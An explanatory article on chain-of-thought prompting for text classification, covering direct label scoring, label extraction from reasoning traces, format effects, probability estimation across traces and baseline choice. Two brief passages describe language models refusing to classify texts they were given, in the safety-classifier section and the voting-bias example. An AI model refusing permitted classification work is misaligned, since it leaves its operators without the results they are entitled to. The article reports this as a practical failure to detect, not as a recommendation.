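# Chain-of-thought prompting in classification: the problem of long, variable responses and the evidence that it works

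## What is classification with a language model, and what does chain-of-thought prompting add?

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2022 for problems such as school arithmetic, which people also work out in steps. Classification is an older and simpler task in which a program takes an input, such as an email, a product review or a doctor's note, and returns one label from a fixed list. A language model can be asked to reason first and then name the label, but the combination is awkward because a classifier has to return the same short kind of answer every time, often with a probability and often at high volume, and the length of a response that includes reasoning isn't known in advance.

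A classifier maps an input x to one label y in a finite set, written {1, …, C} for C classes in *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026). The input can be anything that a computer stores as numbers. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a program that tells cats from dogs maps the 30,000 numbers in a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels to 0 or 1. Label sets for text are often just as small, but some are larger. The 22 English datasets assembled in *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) to compare classifiers range from two labels for film reviews to 77 for bank customers' questions. The set is closed whatever its size, so a program that accepts only "positive" or "negative" cannot use the answer "mixed".

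### The direct route

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each run of the network on a text, called a forward pass, computes the probability that each token in the model's vocabulary comes next. To produce a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this for each new token.

Classification needs only one of these runs. The programmer ends the prompt at the exact place where the label should begin and reads the probabilities of the label tokens there. Take this short film review, invented for the purpose:

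> I laughed from start to finish, though I doubt the director wanted me to.

The prompt asks whether the review is positive or negative, quotes it, and stops after the word "Label:". Suppose the model then gives "negative" a probability of 0.54 and "positive" 0.36, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over every other token, "mixed" included. The program ignores that remainder and rescales the two numbers so that they add up to one:

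p(negative) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

It takes the larger and returns "negative". This is a direct answer, a label with no reasoning before it. The 0.60 is also useful because the program can send every review below a threshold, such as 0.75, to a human reader.

Aarab presented the labels to language models as options in a multiple-choice question and chose the option whose token had the highest probability. This method is simplest when a single token stands for each label, but people can find it hard to think of a token that also captures the label's meaning. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) therefore describes an automatic search for suitable tokens.

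A program can also let the model write freely and then look for a label in the text. According to *Beyond the Next Token* (2025), both methods are incomplete. Reading the next token uses a single position in the text, and reading a written answer uses one of the many texts the model might have produced. The second weakness matters more once the answer includes a page of reasoning.

### Reasoning by example and by instruction

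The "scratchpad" was a forerunner of chain-of-thought prompting. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed that large models did well on tasks they could finish in one pass but struggled to add long integers or work out what a program would do. The models did much better after they were trained to write intermediate results in a scratchpad.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without any training. They used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question, and added the working to each example. In one example, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans hold six balls and then adds five and six. The test question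 was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the prompt with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced a zero-shot version, which has no solved examples in the prompt, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. It adds one sentence after the question: "Let's think step by step." A first call to the model produces the reasoning trace, the text that the model writes before its final answer. A second call gives the model the question and the trace, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", which the model completes. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and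 "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly lower than with no added text.

Both papers tested three main kinds of task: arithmetic, commonsense questions and manipulating symbols, such as joining the last letters of several words. Kojima and colleagues added two logic puzzles. Neither group set out to test ordinary text classification, such as sorting reviews or news stories, but some of their tasks look like classification because the answer is yes or no, or one of five options. The table shows some of the results that Wei and colleagues obtained with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

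| Task | Answer | Accuracy, examples with answers only | Accuracy, examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics in several steps | a number | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| SingleOp: arithmetic in one step | a number | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| StrategyQA: questions that combine several facts | yes or no | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| Sports Understanding: is this sentence about sport plausible? | yes or no | 80.5% | 95.4% |
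| CSQA: everyday commonsense | one of five options | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Chain-of-thought prompting tends to help more when a task requires intermediate steps and when direct answers leave more room for improvement, but the pattern is loose. On CSQA, the same method lowered the accuracy of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, from 79.5% to 73.5%, and Kojima and colleagues also found no gain on commonsense questions. The form of the answer does not predict the gain. Two yes-or-no tasks improved by 9 and 15 points, while one-step arithmetic, which has an open-ended answer, did not improve.

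### Why intermediate text helps with such problems

A model computes each new token from the prompt and the text it has already written. In Guo and colleagues' notation, direct answering goes from the input x to the label y, while chain-of-thought prompting goes from x to a trace z and then to y, which depends on both x and z. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the text, the next step only has to add 3 and 6. Without the trace, the model has to get from the question to "9" in a single forward pass. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a scratchpad, a managed workspace in which later steps reuse stored results, from a chain of thought, in which intermediate values merely appear one after another. In both cases, the earlier values remain in the text for later steps to use.

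Wei and colleagues tested two other possible explanations on GSM8K with LaMDA, another Google model. The first was that the extra tokens help only by giving the network more computation. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, it solved 6.4% of the problems, compared with 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with reasoning. The second was that the reasoning only helps the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case it should work equally well after the answer. With the reasoning after the answer, the model solved 6.1%. On Sports Understanding, whose answers are yes or no, the model scored 61.6% with dots and 63.0% with the reasoning after the answer, close to the 59.5% of ordinary prompting and far below the 85.8% with reasoning first. For these models and tasks, then, both the content of the reasoning and its place before the answer mattered.

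Wei and colleagues concluded from these experiments that, as a rule of thumb, chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, when the model is large, and when larger models do little better than small ones at answering directly. Judging a film review seldom meets the first condition. Guo and colleagues argue that text classification depends mainly on grasping meaning and context, and that judgements such as whether a remark is sarcastic do not naturally break down into steps. This is an argument about the nature of the task, and only experiments on classification can settle it.

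Wei and colleagues also noticed that a model choosing between only two or five options can easily reach the right label through bad reasoning. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning before it makes sense. When LaMDA solved a mathematics problem correctly, by contrast, its reasoning was nearly always sound, because the right number is hard to guess.

### The same review with a reasoning trace

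The film review can now go through both routes. The trace below is as invented as the probabilities.

| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Is this film review positive or negative? *(the review)* Label: | Is this film review positive or negative? *(the review)* Let's think step by step. |
| Output | A probability for every token, including 0.54 for "negative" and 0.36 for "positive" | "The writer laughed throughout, which points to enjoyment. The director did not intend the laughter, so the writer is mocking the film. The label is negative." |
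| What the program receives | Two numbers, 0.60 and 0.40 after rescaling | A string of 26 words with a label somewhere in it |

The trace has some value because it picks out the clause that the judgement depends on, so a person who checks the result can disagree with it. But the program now has to find the label in running text, where the word "enjoyment" might mislead a crude search, and the label comes without a probability such as 0.60. A second run on the same review could argue that the writer had a wonderful time, whatever the director wanted, and end in "positive" after twice as many words. A trace can also end in several labels. For example, Kojima and colleagues print a reply to a five-option question about getting in shape that concludes with "B, C, and D".

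### From prompts to thinking modes

The two prompting methods date from a period when models mostly answered at once unless a user prompted them to reason. Developers have since built reasoning into the models themselves. Guo and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1 and o3 and to DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write very long traces through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs. Such a model often has a thinking mode, a built-in setting in which it writes a trace before it answers, with no instruction or worked example from the user. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers reasoned by default and no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off. Other models let users switch reasoning on or off. Some new commercial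 products, called "decision models", instead take the direct route by scoring a fixed set of options in a single pass and returning no text.

Chain-of-thought prompting and thinking modes create the same practical problem, because both produce a long text when the program needs only a label. But chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, while thinking modes rely on training aimed at reasoning, so a gain or loss measured with one may not hold for the other.

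### How to measure a classifier

Suppose a website uses a classifier to catch abusive comments. Out of 100 comments, 10 are abusive and 90 are harmless. The classifier flags 8 of the abusive ones and, by mistake, 9 of the harmless ones. A "positive" case here is an abusive comment, because that is what the classifier looks for, not a favorable one as in a positive review.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
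|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all inputs that get the right label | (8 + 81) / 100 = 89% |
| Recall, or true positive rate | share of positive cases that the classifier catches | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| False positive rate | share of negative cases that the classifier wrongly flags | 9 / 90 = 10% |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of all classes, each class counting equally | (0.59 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.76 |
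| Calibration | how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies | of 50 comments with a stated 0.8 chance of abuse, about 40 should be abusive |
| Brier score | squared distance between predicted probabilities and the true outcome; lower is better | the film review, if truly negative: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. Here precision for abuse is 8 / 17, or 0.47, which together with a recall of 0.80 gives an F1 of 0.59. The harmless class scores 0.94. A program that never flags anything would be right about 90 comments in 100, which is more accurate than the real classifier, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.47. Aarab made macro-F1 the main measure because it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. Macro-F1 also shows that some classification tasks are much harder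 than others. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.90 on sentiment and 0.32 on emotion, answering directly in both cases.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Flagging every comment with at least a 0.3 chance of abuse catches more abuse than flagging only those at 0.7 or above, but it also wrongly flags more innocent people's comments.

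Calibration and the Brier score need probabilities. Researchers average the Brier score over many inputs, and some sum the squared errors of all the labels, which doubles the score in a two-label task (0.32 for the film review instead of 0.16). A label given without a probability counts as complete certainty, so it scores 0 when it is right and, without this summing, 1 when it is wrong. If the film review were positive, the direct answer's probability of 0.60 for "negative" would score 0.36, and the bare "negative" at the end of the trace would score 1.

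## How are a label and its probability obtained from a long response?

A program that receives a reasoning trace, like the one for the film review, must find the label and often estimate its probability. Finding the label mostly takes careful engineering. Estimating the probability is harder because it changes with each reasoning trace.

### Finding the label

The simplest method is to ask the model to end with a fixed line, such as "The label is negative", and find it with a regular expression, a pattern that software matches against text. In a five-level sentiment task, a search for "positive" also matches "very positive", so Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, searched for the longest labels first. If the response includes a reasoning trace, the search should also start from the end, since the model may mention several labels before giving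 its final one.

Models often don't write the requested line exactly. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scored answers to the GSM8K mathematics problems both with a strict pattern, "The final answer is" followed by a number, and with a second language model that read the response and extracted the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% with the pattern and 75.5% with the second model. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 25.8% and 69.3%. Gaps of this size can be larger than the effect of reasoning that a study set out to measure. A model that extracts answers also makes mistakes, but fewer. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human readers on 293 of 300 responses.

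The second call can also produce the label instead of searching for it, as in Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot method. Constrained decoding can limit that call's output to valid answers by blocking every token that would break a given format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task that joins the last letters of four names, using one model to write the reasoning and another to extract the answer. Restricting the extractor to four letters raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six Qwen models, with the reasoning traces unchanged.

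Many programs instead ask for JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values, and read the label from its field. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested several formats on models that judge other models' answers. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON object somewhere in the response, but only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else, so it is safer to search the response for the object. Cook and Song took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one, which fails if the response contains two objects. *LAPDoc* (2024), a study of questions about documents, handled that case by choosing the object that answered the most questions.

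### When no valid label comes out

These invented endings to the film-review trace show the main ways in which extraction fails.

| The response ends with | Problem | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "…so the writer is mocking the film." | no label | ask a second model which label follows |
| "Positive about the evening, negative about the film." | two labels | take the last one, or ask again |
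| "The label is mixed." | a label off the list | ask again with only valid labels allowed |
| "The director did not intend the" | the response reached its token limit | add "Label:" and let the model complete it |

Strict scoring counts a response with no readable label as wrong. Lenient scoring tries to repair it first, and some evaluations leave it out. Suppose that 85 of 100 responses contain the right label in the right format, 5 contain a wrong label and 10 have no readable label, and that repair recovers the right label in 8 of those 10. Accuracy is 85% under strict scoring, 93% under lenient scoring and 94% (85 of 90) if the unreadable responses are left out. The strict figure measures the whole system, including its software, while the lenient figure is closer to the quality of the model's judgement.

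Cook and Song scored strictly, whereas Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick wanted to measure reasoning separately from formatting. In *The Format Tax* (2026), they first tried to read the structured output, then fell back on pattern matching. For mathematics, they used a language model to judge the answers because pattern matching missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup, which exaggerated the harm done by formatting.

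A result from Tam and colleagues shows how much the rule for extracting the label can matter. Claude 3 Haiku had to choose one of 49 diseases for a patient. It was right 52.0% of the time when it answered in JSON and 6.9% of the time when it answered in YAML, another structured format. But software could not read 86.7% of the YAML responses. If those counted as wrong, about half of the readable ones were right (6.9 / 13.3), about the same share as in JSON. The lower YAML score was therefore probably due to punctuation errors rather than worse diagnoses.

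Such failures are now rare for short, direct answers. Cook and Song measured error rates from 0.22% for the smallest model in the Gemma 4 family down to 0.01% for the largest. Long traces, however, can still hit the token limit. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to solve hard mathematics problems inside a detailed JSON object. Accuracy fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5%, largely because responses ran out of tokens before they reached the answer. Excluding these truncated responses could overstate a classifier's accuracy, since difficult inputs may well produce the longest traces.

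A safety classifier can also refuse to discuss the text it should classify. Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, found that software can often detect a refusal before the model writes it. A simple program that used only the probabilities for the first token of a reply distinguished refusals from greetings, thanks and ordinary replies with at least 97% accuracy on each of seven models. A system could then stop generating the reply early and send the input to another model or a person.

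### Why the reasoning has to come before the label

A JSON response to the film review might look like this:

```
{"label": "negative",
 "explanation": "The director did not intend the laughter."}
```

It contains a reason, but the reason had no part in the choice. A model writes from left to right, so the explanation did not exist when the model chose "negative". In symbols, with e for the explanation:

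p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

If the label field comes before the explanation field, the probability of label y given input x is p(y | x), the same as for a direct answer, and the explanation cannot change it. If the explanation field comes first, its text becomes a trace z, and the label depends on it through p(y | x, z). This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which reasoning placed after the answer scored about the same as no reasoning.

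The order of fields inside the JSON object matters less in a thinking mode, because the model writes a trace before the object begins. Without a thinking mode, an ordinary software setting can stop the model from reasoning before it answers, and the user may not notice. Tam and colleagues used "JSON mode", which guarantees valid JSON, and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every response to the last-letter task. Its accuracy was 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free text. Fan found a similar problem with function calling, where a model fills in the inputs of a software function. When forced to call a function, GPT-4o-mini wrote no reasoning first and solved 10% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 60% in free text.

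Asking a model for the right order doesn't guarantee it either. In a contract-reading task described in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra had to label 17 statements in a specified order. In all 180 test responses, it gave every statement a valid label but sorted the statements by their identifiers instead. In one matched pair of requests, a label changed from correct to incorrect when the requested order changed, although the statement was fifteenth in both responses. One pair isn't enough to rule out chance variation, but the case is a good reason to check the order in the response itself.

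### Does a required format lower accuracy?

Tam and colleagues compared free text, in which the model reasoned before answering, with several structured formats. Stricter formats generally hurt performance more on reasoning problems, but they often helped on classification. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for free text and JSON mode.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLaMA 3 8B |
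|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters of several words | 56.7 → 1.8 | 65.4 → 0.7 | 70.1 → 7.6 |
| Diagnosis, 49 diseases | 44.1 → 51.9 | 41.6 → 84.9 | 12.0 → 22.6 |
| Financial text, 5 topics | 63.0 → 66.0 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.3 → 54.8 |
| Plausible sentence about sport? | 67.2 → 76.8 | 79.9 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 72.1 |
| Stereotype classification | 72.7 → 78.1 | 68.6 → 67.2 | 65.3 → 74.6 |

JSON mode did better than free text in 9 of the 12 classification comparisons, but some of the gains are smaller than the variation between prompts. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's free-text score on sport had a standard deviation of 26.8 points across wordings. Tam and colleagues suggested that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers, but this kind of setting only guarantees valid JSON and doesn't by itself limit a field to the permitted labels. Another possible explanation is that the models also put the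 label first on these tasks, in which case the table would partly compare direct answers with reasoning. Tam and colleagues reported the order of the fields for the last-letter task but not for classification, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Later studies looked for the cause of the losses on reasoning problems. Lee and colleagues compared prompts that only asked for a format with constrained decoding under the same prompts. Among open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of them showed it even without constrained decoding, when the prompt only asked for the format. Letting the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that constrained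 decoding was at least as accurate as unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format stayed the same.

Fan's results suggest that the accuracy lost by requiring JSON depends on how hard the task is for the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 89.3% of the hard mathematics problems with free reasoning and 88.7% in JSON, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

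These later experiments test mathematics, science questions and puzzles more than ordinary classification. In the closest comparison, Cook and Song had models label news posts, bank queries and other texts without chain-of-thought reasoning. Average accuracy was 72.4% for a plain label and 72.3% for a label in JSON. The large JSON gains of 2024 therefore seem to come more from the models and settings used than from a general advantage of JSON for classification.

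### Each trace has its own probability

A model that reasons first writes a trace z with probability p(z | x) and then a label with probability p(y | x, z). The label probability takes every possible trace into account:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

No computer can calculate this sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 different texts of just 50 tokens. The probability of the direct answer can't replace the sum, because it is the probability after an empty trace. Kainan and Zychlinski created this situation by giving reasoning models an empty thinking section and reading the next token.

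Suppose that a safety classifier receives an ambiguous message and that its traces fall into three kinds. All the numbers are invented.

| How the trace interprets the message | Share of traces | Probability of "unsafe" after the trace | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| as a threat | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 |
| as a joke | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| as a quotation from a film | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| **Label probability** | | | **0.503** |

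Averaged over all runs, the model's probability that the message is unsafe is 0.503, almost an even split. But a single run returns 0.99, 0.02 or 0.01, and half of all runs return 0.99.

A label's probability is easy to read after a reasoning trace. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, let the model finish its reasoning, added the opening of a "classification" field and took the probabilities of the two label tokens at that point. They could do the same at any earlier point by stopping the trace there. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% at the end. A program can get a label in the same way from a response that runs out of tokens, but the label's probability depends on where the text stopped.

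The rise is expected when text leads to a conclusion. Once a trace includes the claim that a message is a threat, "unsafe" is the likely next word, even if the claim is wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 200 problems by asking models that handle images and text to reason and answer repeatedly, with their earlier answers still in the context. After one round, the probability of the answer was already close to 1. The answer doesn't have to appear word for word in the trace for this to happen, as long as the reasoning leads to it.

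Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, measured how spread out token probabilities were on tasks with fixed options, including yes-or-no questions. Chain-of-thought prompting made the probabilities much more concentrated. The researchers generated one deterministic response per question, so they measured the model's certainty along one trace and couldn't tell whether other traces would have ended in a different label.

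A concentrated probability distribution leaves less information for a program to use. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking a model's most likely grade with averaging all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, direct answers beat chain-of-thought prompting in 30 of 40 cases, as one would expect if reasoning removes the uncertainty that the average relies on.

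### Voting and averaging over traces

Although the sum is out of reach, sampling can estimate it. Self-consistency draws several traces for one input and takes the majority label, and the share of votes for a label is an estimate of its probability. Guo and colleagues describe the method as Monte Carlo marginalization, which means replacing a sum over all cases with an average over random ones. For n independent traces, the typical error of the vote share is:

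standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In the example, p is 0.503, so an estimate from ten votes has a standard error of 0.16. About a third of the time, "unsafe" would receive at most three votes or at least seven. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require about 2,500 traces for this one message, far too many for a classifier with a high volume of inputs.

Voting is much better at finding the label than at measuring its probability. If a label has a probability of 0.9, a majority of ten traces gives that label 99.8% of the time, but the vote share has a standard error of 0.09. A label with a probability of 0.02 gets no votes in 82% of samples of ten, so ten votes can't reliably distinguish a risk of 2% from one of 0.1%. This is a serious limitation when a threshold has to keep false alarms rare.

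A program can average the probabilities that it reads after the ten traces. Reducing each trace to a single vote seems wasteful when the model also supplies a probability. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on the idea of adding up the support for each answer across sampled traces, so that an answer can be chosen because many plausible traces lead to it, even if no single trace dominates.

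In the example, however, averaging reduces the standard error only from 0.158 to 0.154. The variance of a single vote shows why:

p(1 − p) = variance between traces + average variance within a trace
0.250 = 0.237 + 0.013

Averaging removes only the uncertainty that remains once a trace is complete, which is 0.013. Almost all of the variation comes from which trace the model writes. Averaging helps little here because the traces end in near-certainty. If their probabilities were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.99, 0.02 and 0.01, the label probability would be 0.51, and averaging ten traces would reduce the error from 0.158 to 0.064.

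Another method is to use the answer from the trace to which the model gives the highest probability. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares this with self-consistency and proves that, with unlimited samples, the model error of voting is no larger than that of this method if every wrong trace leads to a different wrong answer. This assumption is roughly true for arithmetic, where mistakes produce many different answers. It cannot hold for a classifier with two labels, because all the wrong traces end in the same wrong label and can outvote the right one. More votes bring the program's estimate closer to the model's own label probability, which may be wrong.

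The sampling settings also affect what the votes measure. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and values below 1 favour likely tokens even more. Votes at a temperature of 0.5 therefore estimate the probabilities of a sharpened version of the model. The output format may have a similar effect. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to make open choices, such as naming a tree, in prose and in a structured format. The structured format shifted answers towards the most common choices on average, although the change was significant for only 6 of the 44 models when each was tested individually. Vote shares from prose and from JSON may therefore not be interchangeable.

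Unreadable responses can also bias the vote. Cook and Song left them out, so if two of ten samples failed, they divided by eight. This is harmless if the failures are random. But if six of ten traces would have led to "unsafe" and the model refused to finish two of those six, the share of "unsafe" votes would fall from 6 in 10 to 4 in 8.

### Asking the model to state a probability

A program can also ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "very confident". This needs only one response and no access to token probabilities. That access can be limited. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two commercial models that Kainan and Zychlinski tested, returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which may not cover a list of 77 labels.

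A stated probability is also generated text, so if the model writes it after a trace, it depends on that trace just as the label does. In the safety example, a model that has interpreted the message as a threat has no record of the other traces it might have written, in which the message is a joke or a quotation. The stated probability therefore has no fixed relation to the sum over traces, unless training happened to teach the model one.

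Cook and Song compared these methods on five datasets without using chain-of-thought reasoning. The table shows the Brier score, calculated here only for the predicted label, and two other measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

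| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten votes | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated on a five-step verbal scale, after the label | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Token probabilities of the whole label | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if its answer is true | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |

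The choice of method hardly affects accuracy, but it greatly affects the confidence. Token probabilities are best at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters when a program sends doubtful cases to a person. The verbal scale comes closest to the observed accuracy on average, but its five steps are too coarse for setting a precise threshold. A developer can often correct poor calibration with a small labelled sample, but a poor ranking of cases is harder to fix.

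Voting did badly in this test, probably in part because the model answered without reasoning and at a temperature of 0.5. In that setting, a model tends to return the same label ten times, so the votes carry little information. Different reasoning traces would produce more disagreement. Token probabilities did well on direct answers, but that result doesn't carry over to a probability read after a single trace, which is a different quantity. Chegini and colleagues did test token probabilities and stated confidence with reasoning, and token probabilities again did much better when false alarms had to be rare.

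### Labels that take several tokens

So far each label has been a single token, but many are longer. A model may write "very positive" as "very" and then "positive", and the first token doesn't distinguish it from "very negative". The probability of a whole label after a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens s₁ to s_T:

p(y | x, z) = p(s₁ | x, z) · p(s₂ | x, z, s₁) · … · p(s_T | x, z, s₁, …, s_{T−1})

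Longer labels tend to have a smaller product of token probabilities, since each further token multiplies the result by a number below 1. There are several ways to compensate, and they can give different results. For example, a filter might have the labels "spam" and "not spam". After one trace, the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and "not" a probability of 0.5. After "not", the word "spam" has a probability of 0.6, and the rest goes to continuations such as "not sure".

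- **Whole labels:** "spam" has 0.40 and "not spam" has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Rescaled to add up to one, they become 0.57 and 0.43, and the answer is "spam".
- **Token by token:** constrained decoding first rescales 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.44 and 0.56. After "not", only "spam" is allowed, so its probability becomes 1. The answer is "not spam", with 0.56.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed trace, constrained decoding never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the format permits it. In this example, the probability of "spam" does rise, from 0.40 to 0.44, but the probability of "not spam" rises more, from 0.30 to 0.56, so a program that takes the more probable label changes its answer from "spam" to "not spam".

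Conflicts like this seem to be uncommon in practice. When Cook and Song scored plain-text labels with several such rules, average accuracy was 0.723 with every rule. The choice of rule mattered more for labels inside JSON, where dividing by the number of tokens gave an accuracy of 0.681, compared with 0.713 for the plain product. They also tried scoring only the positions where labels differ, which removed 88% to 96% of the steps on the three datasets with the most labels and changed the results little.

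A simpler solution is to replace every label with a one-token code, such as A, B or C. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, perhaps because a letter doesn't convey the label's meaning. Some codes still take two tokens. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of Llama Guard, a safety classifier whose category "S1" consists of "S" and "1", and uses the probability of the last token in place of the whole label's probability. This is reasonable when all the categories begin with the same letter, but it would fail for "spam" and "not spam", which end in the same word.

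When the model reasons before answering, the program has to repeat this calculation for every trace, because each trace changes the probabilities of all the label's tokens. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) calculates the probability of every answer option after each sentence of a trace. These probabilities show how the model's preference changes during the trace, and a separate program uses them to decide whether to stop at one trace or sample more.

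## What should reasoning be compared with?

The gain from reasoning is accuracy with a reasoning trace minus accuracy with a direct answer, the baseline. A small gain can mean that the trace added little or that the "direct" answers already contained reasoning. Models often work through a problem in writing even when the prompt asks only for the answer. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could reason before answering.

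### Requested and forced answers

To measure the effect, Ariel and colleagues put each question to a model in three ways. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they told it to think step by step. For the requested baseline, they told it to give only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

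One question is which number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. In the requested baseline, a Qwen model explained the rule for dividing by a fraction anyway and reached the right answer, 3/2, in 84 tokens. Its forced answer was "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, it wrote 218 tokens and again reached 3/2.

The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each condition used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. Ariel and colleagues kept a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until the end to test their findings. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and its forced answers could be up to 64 tokens long because some are long names.

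On both mathematics sets, 43% of requested answers were longer than 16 tokens, compared with 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so a language model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for reasoning steps. It found one in at most 1% of the short answers, but in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. A stricter prompt that forbade working "under any circumstances" still produced long answers a third of the time.

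The extra text improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought prompting.

### How much the baseline changes the result

The clearest case is Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its thinking mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The model had answered 79% of the requests at length. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be the forced gain times the share of short answers:

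(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points

This is close to the measured 2.7, so reasoning inside the baseline accounts for most of the gap. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, on a smaller sample of 100 questions from each benchmark, with gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
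| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

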